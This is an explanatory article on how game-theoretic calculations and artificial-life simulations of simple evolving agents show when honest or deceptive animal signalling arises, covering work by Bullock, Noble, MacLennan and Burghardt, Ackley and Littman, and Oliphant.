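# When simulated evolution produces honest versus deceptive signalling

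## What are honest and deceptive signals, and how is their evolution simulated?

Animals signal to one another with sounds, colours, scents and movements. Since the 1970s biologists have argued over why these signals are mostly reliable, when a sender could often gain from a false one. Behaviour leaves no fossils, so some researchers study the question with computer simulations. They let populations of very simple simulated animals evolve, and record whether honest signalling appears, lasts or gives way to deception.

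When a parent starling brings food to the nest, the chicks gape, stretch their necks and call, and the parent puts the food into one of the open mouths. The chick is the sender and the parent is the receiver. Begging counts as a signal because it evolved for its effect on parents, and because the parents' response to it evolved as well. A receiver can also learn from a cue, which is something that did not evolve to inform it. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) gives the example of chemicals in human sweat, which mosquitoes use to find where to feed.

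A parent shares genes with its chicks, so it gains by feeding a hungry chick. But selection favours chicks that demand more food than is best for the parent to give. Biologists call this a conflict of interest because selection on the sender (here, the chick) favours a different outcome from selection on the receiver (the parent). Searcy and Nowicki describe degrees of conflict, from relatives, whose interests overlap, to a courting male and the female he courts, whose interests diverge, to two rivals for one territory, whose interests are directly opposed.

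An honest signal varies with the state of the sender, or of the world, reliably enough for receivers to gain on average by responding to it. A signal can meet this standard while giving the receiver little information. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, filmed spotless starlings in 24 wild broods and also tested chicks in the laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. Hungrier chicks begged harder, but posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food, and only the extremes of hunger were easy to distinguish. Parents may still do better by watching the display than by ignoring it, and if so, the begging is an honest but imprecise signal.

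As a working definition, a sender deceives when it gains from a response that would suit the receiver if something false were true. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, describes birds in which about half of a sentry's alarm calls come when no predator is near. The flock dives for cover, and the sentry eats the food the flock has left exposed. The definition doesn't require the sentry to intend anything, which is convenient for simulations but causes difficulties discussed in a later section.

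### Two expectations about cost

Many early students of animal behaviour assumed that signals exist to share information, partly because they thought selection worked for the good of the group or the species. By the 1970s most biologists saw selection as acting mainly on individuals and their genes, and honesty then needed explaining. If a sender can benefit from a false signal, selection should favour false signals. Once those are common, receivers should stop responding. Senders then no longer benefit from signalling, and the exchange should disappear. Yet signalling persists in nature, as when chicks beg and their parents feed them.

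Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978, and again in a revised version in 1984, that signalling is fundamentally a way of manipulating others. Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, explains the 1984 version with the example of a dog's bared teeth. Dogs bare their teeth before biting, so a rival that retreats when it sees them avoids a wound. Once rivals retreat from bared teeth, a dog with no intention of biting can gain by baring them. Selection then favours rivals that are harder to impress, and in turn dogs that add growling, bristling and staring. Krebs and Dawkins expected manipulative senders and sceptical receivers to push each other towards ever costlier signals, with no guarantee that the signalling would last.

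Krebs and Dawkins expected the reverse when both parties gain from the response. A honeybee that has found nectar does not have to overcome resistance from her hive-mates, because they are close relatives and benefit from going where she directs them. Selection should then favour receivers that respond to the slightest signal and senders that put as little effort into signalling as they can while still being noticed. Krebs and Dawkins called such signals "conspiratorial whispers" and suggested that field biologists may have overlooked many of them because they are quiet.

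Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed a different role for cost, as a test of the signaller's quality. A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to see and slower to escape them. Zahavi reasoned that a male who has survived with a long train has passed a test, so a peahen who prefers long trains gets a male of proven quality. A poor male cannot bluff, because the train would kill him. This is the handicap principle, which Zahavi later extended from courtship to all kinds of signals. The principle is now disputed. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, conclude that neither theory nor evidence supports it, and that cost can matter to honesty without working as he proposed.

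Both accounts predict extravagant signals where interests conflict, so a peacock's train fits either. Krebs and Dawkins see the extravagance as the result of an arms race, and the signal may carry little information and may not last. Zahavi argues instead that the extravagance makes the signal informative and keeps it so. Noble argues that observations of living animals often cannot decide between such theories, because theories that differ on how a behaviour evolved may predict the same behaviour today. A model can at least show whether the proposed process would work as its proponents say.

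### A game with sixteen pairings

The models start from a mathematical game, which lists what each party can do and what each combination of moves earns. Payoffs stand for fitness, the number of offspring an animal can expect. In 1997 the computer scientist Seth Bullock described a very small game of this kind in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, extending one that Hurd had published two years earlier. The sender is in one of two states, High or Low, which the receiver cannot see. The sender signals either East, which leaves its payoff unchanged, or West, which reduces it, and the receiver answers Up or Down. Senders in either state do better if the answer is Up. Receivers do better answering Up to High senders and Down to Low ones, so the two parties' interests conflict only when the sender is Low.

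The abstract labels are easier to follow as a nest. Let High be a hungry chick and Low a fed one, West begging and East silence, Up feeding and Down refusing. A sender's strategy fixes what it does in each state, which allows four:

- A Cynic never begs.
- An Honest chick begs only when hungry.
- A Liar begs only when fed.
- A Bluffer always begs.

Parents, the receivers, also have four strategies. A Mean parent never feeds its chicks, a Generous parent always does, a Believer feeds chicks that beg, and a Non-Believer feeds chicks that keep quiet. The table shows the parent's response in all sixteen pairings of chick and parent strategies, first to a fed chick and then to a hungry one.

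| Sender | Mean | Believer | Non-Believer | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynic | refuse, refuse | refuse, refuse | feed, feed | feed, feed |
| Honest | refuse, refuse | **refuse, feed** | **feed, refuse** | feed, feed |
| Liar | refuse, refuse | **feed, refuse** | **refuse, feed** | feed, feed |
| Bluffer | refuse, refuse | feed, feed | refuse, refuse | feed, feed |

The parent's response depends on whether the chick is hungry only in the four pairings in bold. In the other twelve, either the chick behaves the same whether hungry or fed, or the parent ignores the chick's behaviour. Only two of the four serve the parent, because a chick gets food exactly when it is hungry if an Honest chick is paired with a Believer or a Liar with a Non-Believer. The second pairing swaps the meanings of begging and silence. Bullock chose the name "Liar" because begging is the costly act and so the natural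 way to announce need, but a Liar among Non-Believers misleads nobody. Honesty in this game therefore depends on how the sender and receiver are paired, not on the signal alone.

### What a stability calculation gives

The standard tool for such games is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. An ESS is a strategy that no rare alternative, or mutant, can invade once nearly everyone uses it. A strategy passes this test if it scores better against itself than any mutant scores against it. If a mutant ties, the strategy must score better against that mutant than the mutant scores against itself. In a game with two roles, the test applies to a pair of strategies, and the pair passes only if neither a mutant sender nor a mutant receiver gains.

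An example with values from the range Bullock explored illustrates the test. Suppose food is worth 40 to any chick, a parent gets 40 for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one, and hungry and fed chicks are equally common. Begging lowers a hungry chick's payoff by 20 and a fed chick's by 60. Among Believers, an Honest chick nets 20 when hungry and nothing when fed, an average of 10. A Bluffer nets 20 when hungry but loses 20 when fed, so it averages zero, as does a Cynic. A Liar averages less than zero. Among Honest chicks, a Believer is always right and gets 40, while Mean and Generous parents average 20 and Non-Believers get nothing. No mutant chick or parent does better, so the combination of Honest chicks and Believer parents is stable.

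If begging instead reduces a fed chick's payoff by only 30, the Bluffer makes a net gain of 10 when fed and averages 15, compared with the Honest chick's 10. Bluffers can therefore invade an honest population.

Stable outcomes need not be fully honest. Theorists call an equilibrium separating if signals completely reveal the sender's state. In a pooling equilibrium, senders in different states all signal alike, so the signal reveals nothing about their state. In a hybrid equilibrium, signals partly reveal the state because some senders bluff. For instance, needy chicks always beg, and less needy chicks sometimes do. With more than two states, senders in neighbouring states can signal alike while those in distant states signal differently, and Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think their starlings may be doing something similar.

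An ESS calculation assumes that the population already uses the candidate strategy. It cannot be used to determine whether a population that started with other strategies would reach that one, or what happens when the candidate fails the test. In the second example, honesty can be invaded, but we cannot tell from the calculation whether Bluffers would then take over, parents would stop responding, or the two sides would keep changing in response to each other indefinitely.

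### Setting the game in motion

Replicator dynamics add time. These equations make a strategy's share of the population grow when it does better than average and shrink when it does worse. If *x* is the share, *f* the strategy's payoff and *f̄* the population's average payoff, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

If every parent in the second example is a Believer and the chicks are 10% Bluffers and 90% Honest, the average chick's payoff is 10.5 and Bluffers earn 4.5 more than that. When Bluffers reach 90%, the average is 14.5 and they earn only 0.5 more. Their share grows slowly at 10% because there are few Bluffers to reproduce, and slowly at 90% because they barely beat the average. It grows fastest when they are half the chicks. Parent strategies also change in frequency, following their own equations. A Believer earns 40 per encounter among Honest chicks but only 20 among Bluffers, which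 is no more than a parent that ignores begging earns. Because each population's success depends on the make-up of the other, the simulation has to track both together.

Researchers can solve the equations from many starting mixtures to map each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting populations that evolve to it. An honest equilibrium with a small basin may be stable but hard to reach, and theorists treat attainability separately from stability. In their basic form, the equations assume an infinite, well-mixed population and never introduce a strategy that was absent at the start.

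A genetic algorithm drops those assumptions. It is a program that holds a finite population of strategies, scores them, copies the better ones with occasional random errors, and repeats this for many generations. Bullock placed one sender and one receiver in each cell of a 25-by-25 grid and coded every strategy as two binary digits. In each generation, he gave every sender a random state and had it play once with the receiver in its cell. To fill each place in the next generation, the program drew six candidate parents from nearby and copied the one with the highest score, with a 1% chance of altering each digit. He ran the simulation for 500 generations under each of several hundred combinations of signal costs.

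Senders inherited their strategy but not their state. If the quality a signal advertises were also inherited, receivers' preference for it would tend to make all senders alike over the generations. There would then be no differences left to signal, and signalling would tend to die out for reasons unrelated to deception.

In runs with payoffs like those of the second example, where bluffing can invade, senders became a fluctuating mixture of Honest and Bluffer rather than all bluffing, while most receivers remained Believers. Bullock attributes this to weak negative feedback between the two sides. The more Bluffers there are, the less a parent gains by believing, and once enough parents stop heeding the signal, bluffing leaves senders worse off. Because the mixture keeps changing, a stability calculation that looks for a single uninvadable strategy would miss it.

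The outcome also depended on the starting population. Bullock began some populations with everyone Honest and Believing, others with random strategies, and others with only Cynics and Mean receivers. Wherever the calculation had found an honest ESS, populations that began honest stayed honest in every run. Random populations often failed to become honest when the response was worth more to High senders (50) than to Low ones (30). Their senders ended up mostly Cynics and their receivers mostly Non-Believers, with shifting minorities of Liars and Generous receivers. Such a population can get stuck because, as the table shows, Non-Believers feed silent chicks, so a Cynic is already fed and would only lose by begging.

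Noble draws the same distinction as a rule of method. Starting a simulation with a population that already communicates tests whether signalling can last, while starting with a silent one tests whether it can begin, as it must have done in the ancestry of every animal that signals. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, applied the rule to a different game, in which a sender may or may not announce a find such as food. He evolved 100 individuals for 500 generations from each kind of start. When the reward for responding was large enough, the honest populations went on communicating and the silent ones stayed silent, although communication would have raised their average fitness. Receivers in the silent populations had evolved to respond whatever the sender did, a habit Noble named "blind optimism", so a sender would have lost fitness by signalling and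 gained nothing in return.

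## What did the first artificial life simulations of communication find?

Bullock and Noble took up the subject after several years of work in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building lifelike processes, especially evolution, in software. The first researchers in the field to experiment on communication mostly wanted to know whether signalling could arise among agents that began without it. They found that it arises readily when both signaller and receiver benefit. When only the receiver benefits, signalling tends to decay or become deceptive, unless agents deal repeatedly with the same partners or live and breed mainly among neighbours.

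### Worlds in which both parties profit

In *Synthetic Ethology*, MacLennan (1990) proposed studying communication among artificial creatures in an artificial world because he thought natural life was too complicated for controlled experiments. His experiment with Gordon Burghardt, published a few years later, became one of the most cited in the field. *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication* (Noble and Cliff, 1996) describes it step by step. Each of 100 agents had one of eight private situations, which no other agent could perceive. All the agents could perceive a single public symbol, which also had eight possible values. MacLennan and Burghardt compared the private situations to separate hunting grounds into which different prey wander, and the public symbol to air that can carry only one sound at a time.

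On its turn, an agent either replaced the public symbol with one of its own or performed one of eight actions. If the action matched the private situation of the agent that had last set the symbol, both agents scored a point. Otherwise neither did. Each agent inherited a table of 64 entries that fixed its move for every combination of private situation and public symbol. Private situations changed at random every five turns. Every fifty turns, the program bred one new agent, usually from high scorers, to replace another, usually a low scorer. A run lasted 5,000 of these breeding cycles.

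The first agents had random tables, so their symbols meant nothing. To check whether any later rise in scores came from signalling, MacLennan and Burghardt also ran the same starting population with the public symbol scrambled after every move. Scores barely rose in that run, and rose about 26 times as fast when the symbol was left alone. By the end of the unscrambled run, particular symbols appeared mainly in particular situations.

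Agents in this simulation could not gain by lying. If an agent set a misleading symbol, the receiver performed the wrong action and both agents missed a point. The other 98 agents lost nothing, so the sender fell behind them. MacLennan and Burghardt were open about this design choice. They wanted the simplest world in which communication could evolve, and they used a definition of communication that requires a likely benefit to the signaller or its group.

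Werner and Dyer had given senders and receivers a similar shared interest in 1991. On a two-dimensional grid, they placed females that could see but not move and males that could move but not see. A pair could mate only if the male found the female by chance or she guided him to her, so a female that sent a male the wrong way would have lost a mating herself. As Noble recounts, the females evolved signals that steered males towards them, and the males evolved to follow these signals.

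Noble finds such results unsurprising. He compares them to drivers settling on one side of the road because every driver prefers a shared rule to head-on collisions. But he credits MacLennan and Burghardt with showing that initially meaningless symbols can acquire shared uses when everyone gains from accurate communication.

### What a replication changed

Noble and Cliff each rewrote MacLennan and Burghardt's program from the published description, so that they could check one version against the other. They ran each condition 20 times, whereas MacLennan and Burghardt had reported a single run of each as typical. They also repeated a third condition, in which agents could learn. Whenever an agent performed the wrong action, the program corrected the entry in the agent's table that had produced it. The table shows how much the average score rose per 10,000 breeding cycles.

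| Condition | MacLennan and Burghardt | Noble and Cliff, fixed turn order | Noble and Cliff, random turn order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol scrambled | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Communication | 9.72 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Communication and learning | 37.1 | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The replication reproduced the main result that scores rose much faster when agents could communicate. But agents that could learn improved more slowly than agents that could not, whereas MacLennan and Burghardt had found that learning nearly quadrupled the rate of improvement.

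Noble and Cliff never found the source of the discrepancy, but they found that the effect of learning depended on the order in which agents took their turns, which did not represent anything in nature. In the original design the order was fixed, as if the agents sat in a ring, so each agent mostly received symbols from the same near neighbours. An agent whose table the program had just corrected would often meet the same combination on its next four turns, and could collect up to four easy points. When Noble and Cliff shuffled the order at every step, this bonus largely disappeared, and learning sped up the evolution of communication, which it had appeared to hinder under the fixed order.

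They also found a way to score well without exchanging any information. Suppose every agent sets the public symbol only when its private situation is number 3, always uses the same symbol, and performs action 3 at all other times. Agents learn nothing from the symbol because it never changes, but the last sender was almost always in situation 3, so action 3 almost always succeeds. These agents would average 87.5 points, compared with 12.7 at the end of Noble and Cliff's ordinary runs.

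Noble and Cliff saw this arrangement evolve fully only in worlds with fewer situations and symbols, but their standard populations were moving towards it. On average, one symbol came to account for 41% of use, compared with 12.5% if all eight were used equally. When they reduced the number of available symbols, scores generally improved faster, whereas one would expect slower improvement if agents needed a separate symbol for each situation. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that signals are informing anyone, so researchers also need to check whether the signals vary with the sender's situation.

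MacLennan and Burghardt noticed that some symbols stood for two situations and some situations had two symbols, and they suggested that groups of agents might be using different dialects. Noble and Cliff evolved populations for four times as long, until the agents were about 99.5% genetically identical. The ambiguity was still there, so the agents were sharing one inefficient code. Noble and Cliff thought the comparison with human language had made dialects seem more plausible than they were.

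More broadly, Noble and Cliff objected that the experiment combined too many questions. The agents had to evolve both meanings for symbols and a rule for when to send and when to act, and some runs added learning. Using a lookup table may also have mattered, because an agent could respond consistently to one symbol only if eight separate entries agreed. MacLennan and Burghardt reported that communication failed to evolve when they chose parents by a fixed rule instead of by weighted chance. Noble and Cliff compared the experiment to beginning the study of gravity with four or five bodies, and recommended simulations that vary one thing at a time.

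### Speakers with nothing to gain

In 1994, David Ackley and Michael Littman presented a model in which speakers got no tangible benefit from telling the truth. In their abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, they object that earlier models equated effective communication with fitness by rewarding speakers directly when listeners behaved better. Tal (1998) gives the model's design and scores in *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, a seminar summary with the same title as their paper.

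The agents lived in groups of eight, with one group in each cell of a 128-by-128 grid, or about 131,000 agents in total. Each agent moved along its own track, and food or a predator might be at either end. Agents could see only a short way but could hear the others in their group. Because all eight faced the same arrangement of food and predators, whatever one saw was useful to the other seven.

A simulated day consisted of 36 trials of three moves each. After each trial, the program adjusted each agent's score according to the food and predators around it, its position and how much it had tried to move. A small neural network controlled each agent, with 12 units for sensing, 8 for output and 12 in between. Each unit switched on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded zero. A string of 550 binary digits, inherited from two parents, determined the wiring. Ackley and Littman left out mutation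 because they found it too destructive, so new types could arise only from new combinations of existing genes.

They classified each type of agent by what it would score in a group of its own clones. Agents that never moved, the most common behaviour among random agents, scored −696. Agents that ran to one end and turned back if they saw a predator scored −56. The best possible score without communication was −12, so any type that did better must have been communicating. This is a stronger test for communication than rising scores were in MacLennan and Burghardt's world, where agents could improve without passing on any information.

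The outcome depended on how agents moved between groups. Ackley and Littman tried two methods, which they called wind and festivals. Wind carried randomly chosen agents into a neighbouring group. In this version, agents that scored 26 appeared, but agents of the −12 type then evolved a way to mislead them and almost wiped them out. The best scores soon reached 42, but after about 13,000 days the average settled slightly below −12, so the population did no better than it could have done without signalling.

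A type scoring −12 could displace one scoring 26 because those scores come from groups of clones, and in a mixed group, agents that rely on signals can do very badly once some of the signals are false. The eight agents also competed with one another to become parents, so a misleading agent presumably had only to outscore the neighbours it had harmed. Ackley and Littman called agents that exploited honest communicators "information parasites".

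A festival brought together four adjacent groups. Agents with high scores were more likely to become parents, and their child could join a different group. The sets of four shifted over time, so a successful lineage could spread across the whole grid. When Ackley and Littman held a festival every other day and let the wind blow every tenth day, communicators spread farther and faster than under wind alone. A type that scored 58 appeared, but a misleading type that scored −12 soon overran it too.

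Stable communication appeared only when the simulation used festivals alone. Communicators began to emerge after about 5,000 days, the population settled after about 100,000, and the best type scored 142. A single disruptive newcomer could usually no longer destroy a high-scoring group.

The difference between the two methods makes sense because wind could carry a misleading agent to a group of honest communicators however badly its own group was doing. At a festival, breeding depended on scores, and a group that misleading agents had taken over scored only about −12, so that group would have sent few offspring elsewhere. In Tal's account, Ackley and Littman's explanation was that the agents an individual talked to must partly overlap with those it bred with. If the two sets matched completely, agents would have little reason to communicate, and if they hardly overlapped, good communicators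 could not spread. Ackley and Littman credited kinship, since a speaker was mostly "talking to family", but they did not test that explanation directly.

This is weak evidence for the effect of any particular migration scheme, because Tal counted only one or two runs of each version, which took weeks of computing time. Noble saw no prediction about real animals in the comparison between wind and festivals, since no known animal lives on parallel tracks, reproduces without mutation and migrates by festival. His objection is hard to answer as far as real animals are concerned. But in the simulation, misleading signals evolved and destroyed honest communication, which could not occur when both parties shared the reward. This happened although the experimenters had attached no reward to misleading anyone.

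### Honesty without selection on senders

Oliphant (1996), in *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, studied indifferent senders in a much simpler game. One agent observes which of two states holds and sends one of two signals, and the other tries to name the state. Oliphant calls communication Saussurean, after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, when the whole population uses one code, with a different signal for each state, and interprets every signal correctly. Such a code evolved when he rewarded both agents, but not when he rewarded only the receiver, which he considered more realistic. Rewarding only the receiver resembles the situation of an alarm call, because an animal that has already spotted a predator may gain nothing when others escape.

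Sangati (2007), in *Emergence, Evolution and Maintenance of Communication Conventions*, reran Oliphant's experiments with 400 agents and worked out the payoffs. Each agent's strategy combined one of four ways of sending with one of four ways of receiving, giving 16 strategies. New agents copied a neighbour's strategy, with occasional errors, and were more likely to copy a high-scoring neighbour. Senders always got nothing, while receivers averaged 1 if they always identified the state, 0.5 if they did no better than guessing, and 0 if they were always wrong.

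In one run where the agents were reshuffled at every step, agents using a perfect code took over after about 300 steps. Agents that interpreted signals perfectly but always sent the same signal then suddenly replaced them.

The ESS test explains the collapse. Suppose everyone uses the perfect code and a mutant appears that understands it but always sends the same signal. The mutant receives good signals from everyone else, so it scores 1, as they do. When the mutant is the sender, ordinary agents and other mutants both score 0.5. The two types tie at both steps of the test, so selection doesn't remove the mutant. A mutant that swaps the two signals also ties, even though it misinforms every listener. Because an agent's score doesn't depend on its own sending, bad senders can become more common by chance until the signals are no longer useful.

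Honesty failed in Sangati's simulation for a different reason than in Ackley and Littman's. In Ackley and Littman's world, an agent that misled its neighbours weakened the few agents it competed with to reproduce. In Sangati's reshuffled population, an agent's listeners kept changing and were seldom its rivals, and the signalling code decayed because nothing maintained it.

Oliphant found two ways to restore communication without rewarding senders directly. One came from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Agents met the same partner repeatedly and carried two codes. In Sangati's version, each pair exchanged signals 16 times, and an agent used its first code if it had understood its partner's last signal and its second code if it had not. An agent that sent bad signals therefore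 received bad signals in return, so how well it sent signals now affected its own score.

Oliphant's communicators were not very stable under this arrangement. Sangati's explanation is that an agent punishes bad senders only while its two codes differ. If the second code drifts until it is as good as the first, distrusted partners get accurate information too. In Sangati's runs this happened mainly when copying errors were very rare, below about 0.5% for each part of a strategy. A shared code dominated when the error rate was between about 1% and 5%. Above that, errors kept any code from taking over.

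Oliphant's other remedy was giving the population a spatial structure. When Sangati let agents keep the same eight neighbours throughout their lives, a good code spread and lasted even though only receivers scored. New agents copied their neighbours, so good senders tended to live among other good senders and hear accurate signals. Small patches of poor senders also survived. They understood the dominant code and benefited from signals from the agents around them, but communicated badly among themselves.

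In their 2003 survey of the field, *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, Wagner, Reggia and colleagues point out that Oliphant's agents had to mate locally as well as signal locally, and that their offspring had to stay nearby. That fits Ackley and Littman's view that agents must talk to many of the same individuals they breed with. Oliphant, like Ackley and Littman, attributed the effect to kin selection, but other researchers have disputed this.

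In *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, Noble sorts the early models by who benefits when communication succeeds. Both sides gain in the models by MacLennan and Burghardt and by Werner and Dyer. In those by Ackley and Littman and by Oliphant, the receiver gains but the sender gets nothing whether or not communication succeeds. None of the four includes a sender that benefits directly from a receiver's error, as a fed chick does when its parent mistakes it for a hungry one. Ackley and Littman's misleading agents benefited only because their neighbours were also their competitors, and Oliphant's bad senders did not benefit at all. To examine real conflicts of interest, Noble designed a game of announcing food in which the payoff to each party could be set anywhere from a loss to a gain.

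## Can honest signalling evolve when sender and receiver want different things?

The game has two equally likely states. The sender has found food in the high state but not in the low state. It can call, which lowers its fitness by CS, or stay silent. The receiver cannot see the food and must decide whether to approach. Approaching lowers its fitness by CR. If it approaches and the food is there, the sender's fitness also changes by PS and the receiver's by PR, and either change can be a loss. When there is no food, the receiver's choice does not affect the sender's fitness. Unlike the receivers in Bullock's game, these receivers earn no reward for matching the hidden state, so they can ignore the sender whenever that gives them higher fitness.

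Noble treated each pair of PS and PR values as a point on a plane with four quarters. In the cooperative quarter, both parties gain from a successful call. In the altruistic quarter, the receiver gains and the sender loses, as when an animal gives away food it could have eaten alone. In the selfish quarter, the sender gains and the receiver loses. *Co-operative and competitive signalling* suggests mobbing calls as an example, because the caller recruits others to drive off a predator at some risk to themselves. In the last quarter, spite, both lose, so neither should take part. Noble counted only the altruistic and selfish quarters as conflicts of interest, because in those quarters selection favours taking part for only one of the two animals.

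Suppose every sender calls only when it has found food, and every receiver approaches only when it hears a call. A sender with food gets PS − CS by calling and nothing by staying silent. A receiver that hears a call gets PR − CR by approaching and nothing by staying put. As long as both costs are above zero, nobody gains by calling without food or by approaching when there is no call. Honesty is therefore an ESS if

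PS > CS > 0 and PR > CR > 0,

which is possible only in the cooperative quarter.

Noble then evolved populations of 100 agents to see whether communication would evolve where the calculation had ruled it out. Each generation consisted of 500 games between randomly chosen agents, so each agent played an average of five games in each role. Noble fixed both costs at 1 and tested all 121 pairs of whole-number values of PS and PR from −5 to 5. He ran each pair for 500 generations, 25 times from an honest population and 25 times from a silent one. In the silent populations, receivers first evolved for 100 generations while senders were unable to call. He measured communication by how strongly receivers' responses depended on the hidden state, which they could learn about only from signals.

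No stable communication appeared in the altruistic or selfish quarters, whether populations started out honest or silent. Honest populations stayed honest where the calculation predicted they would, and showed some patchy communication where receivers neither gained nor lost. Silent populations began to communicate in a much narrower range of conditions. With PS above 1, signalling evolved when PR was 2 but not when it was 3, 4 or 5.

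### Why signalling fails to start where receivers gain most

The obstacle is the blind optimism of receivers that always respond. In a silent population a receiver has no information, so it can only approach every time or never. Approaching every time brings PR in half the games and costs CR in all of them, so it pays whenever PR is more than 2CR. (If food were present only 10% of the time, PR would have to exceed 10CR.)

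When PS and PR are both 5, senders and receivers in an honest population each average 2 points per game. Under blind optimism, senders average 2.5 because they never lose points by calling, and receivers average 1.5 because half their trips are wasted. Since a call and a trip lose the same number of points, communication would only have moved half a point from sender to receiver, although Noble wrote that it would have raised average fitness here.

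Silence can also last when receivers never respond. Calling then wastes effort, and so does listening for calls that never come. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a paper on evolved robots, notes that this state is evolutionarily stable even if sender and receiver would both benefit from communicating.

### Louder signals where the receiver barely gains

Krebs and Dawkins had predicted that conflict would drive up the cost of signals, which a game with a single call at a fixed cost cannot show. Noble first added a loud call that cost twice as much as the soft one, but calculated that it should not persist. In a population that uses only loud calls, receivers that would also respond to soft calls can spread by chance, because nobody makes soft calls and the difference has no effect. Senders that switch to the soft call then get the same response at half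 the cost.

The next simulation let signal cost vary continuously. Each agent inherited a signal cost for each state, and a threshold that a signal's cost had to exceed before the agent would respond. Stable communication again appeared only in the cooperative quarter, but signals did not always evolve towards the lowest cost. With PS fixed at 5, senders with food used the costliest signals when PR was close to 1, where the receiver just recovers the cost of responding. At higher values of PR, both signal costs and receivers' thresholds were lower. Honest populations started with a signal costing 1, and the cost rose over the 500 generations for all but the highest values of PR, so the costly signals were not left over from the start.

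This is probably because a receiver with little to gain from responding also loses little by refusing. High thresholds for responding can then persist, and a sender with a lot at stake does better to expend whatever is needed to meet them.

This result partly supports the Krebs and Dawkins prediction but changes the conditions under which it applies. Costly persuasion and cheap whispers both evolved where sender and receiver both gain, and the costly kind appeared where the sender gained much more than the receiver. Noble draws the testable prediction that chicks should beg more loudly to their fathers than to their mothers in species where females often mate outside the pair, because a male may be feeding another male's young and so has less to gain from it.

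Just outside the cooperative quarter, with PS at 5 and PR at 0, communication repeatedly appeared and disappeared. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes similar instability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where signals that attract cooperation also create opportunities for exploitation, and no shared response to a signal stays stable for long.

### Two ways to manipulate a receiver

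Krebs and Dawkins wrote about real animals, whose senses evolved for many tasks besides judging signals. Noble thought his basic game was in one sense an unfair test of their idea, so he built two versions in which receivers were easier to exploit.

In the first, receivers had a sensory bias. They earned a bonus for keeping a low threshold, as if the same sense also helped them find food. The bonus was 1 per game at a threshold of zero or below and fell steadily to zero at a threshold of 5. Communication now evolved in the selfish quarter too. The costliest signals appeared there, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted.

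A simple calculation suggests why signals work better on such receivers when senders sacrifice more to make them. Suppose PR is 0, so a receiver loses 1 each time it responds, and senders with food sacrifice 4 per call. A receiver can ignore these calls only by keeping its threshold at 4 or above, which leaves it a bonus of at most 0.2. A receiver with a threshold of zero does better overall, because it keeps the whole bonus and loses an average of only 0.5 per game by responding. If senders sacrificed only a little per call, receivers could ignore the calls more easily, because a threshold just above that amount would lose them little of the bonus.

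Noble doubted that this was a true conflict of interest, since the receivers were doing as well as they could from their two sources of fitness combined. An observer who did not know about the bonus would think they lost fitness by responding. In *Something to talk about*, Bullock describes an aquatic species that swims towards magnetic north, and a predator that attracts it by generating a magnetic field. The prey may keep swimming north indefinitely if the extra food they find outweighs the deaths it causes. Bullock questions whether the predator's field is a signal, because the prey's response did not evolve as part of an exchange with the predator.

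In Noble's second version, thresholds mutated ten times more slowly than signals. Senders again obtained responses in the selfish quarter when PS was high, and the costliest signals again appeared there. With PS at 5 and PR negative, thresholds averaged about 4, much as they had when receivers mutated at the normal rate, so a failure of receivers to adapt in time does not quite explain the result. Noble called it puzzling and left it unexplained.

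Other changes did not extend communication beyond its usual range. Small random errors in how receivers perceived signals made little difference, and large ones destroyed communication. Making the payoffs unpredictable either had no effect or weakened communication. When Noble placed the agents on a grid among their neighbours, communication still did not spread to the conflict quarters.

### Agreement in one state and conflict in the other

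It is not very surprising that honesty fails under conflict, since one side gains nothing from communicating. In the selfish quarter of the basic game, the receiver loses by approaching even when there is food. It should stay put either way, so it has no use for information about whether there is food. In the altruistic quarter, a sender that calls harms itself.

Bullock points out that biologists usually mean a milder conflict, in which the two parties agree in one state and disagree in the other, as with hungry and fed chicks. The receiver therefore needs information, and the sender sometimes has a reason to falsify it.

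Noble tested this case by giving senders the payoff PS whenever the receiver responded, whether or not food was present. Communication broke down almost completely, and receivers settled on always or never responding, depending only on their own payoff. Communication largely recovered when a signal cost five times as much in the low state, the kind of cost difference that later versions of the handicap principle require.

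A small population can signal honestly even when signals are free and sender and receiver want different things. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe a game in which the receiver wants its act to match the state, high or low, and the sender always prefers the act "high". The game has no equilibrium with informative signals. Yet when selection is strong, mutation is very rare and the high state occurs 40% of the time, a small population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% at an equilibrium.

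The population moves into honesty more easily than out of it because the incentives differ in size. When signals carry no information, agents average 0.48 as senders and 0.6 as receivers. With perfect signalling they average 0.88 and 1. Agents play both roles, so they benefit from both increases when the population becomes honest, but a sender that then starts to bluff only raises its average from 0.88 to 1. The effect fades as the population grows. It probably also depends on the temptation to bluff being weak. These payoffs imply that a sender in the low state gets 0.8 when the receiver chooses "low", whereas Noble's senders got nothing from a refusal.

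### Informative signals with no common interest

In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) generated thousands of games at random to find how many could support informative signals, whereas Noble and Huttegger's group had each studied games of their own design. Each random game had three equally likely states, three signals the sender could use without reducing its payoff, and three acts for the receiver to choose from. The sender's and receiver's payoffs for each act in each state were random whole numbers from 0 to 99.

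To measure common interest, they compared how the two parties rank the three acts in each state, and counted the pairs of acts that they rank in opposite order. The count for a state runs from 0 to 3. Their measure is

C = 1 − (average count across the states) / 3.

If sender and receiver disagree about two pairs in each of two states and none in the third, the average is 4/3 and C is 0.56. C ranges from 0, where their rankings are reversed in every state, to 1, where they are identical in every state.

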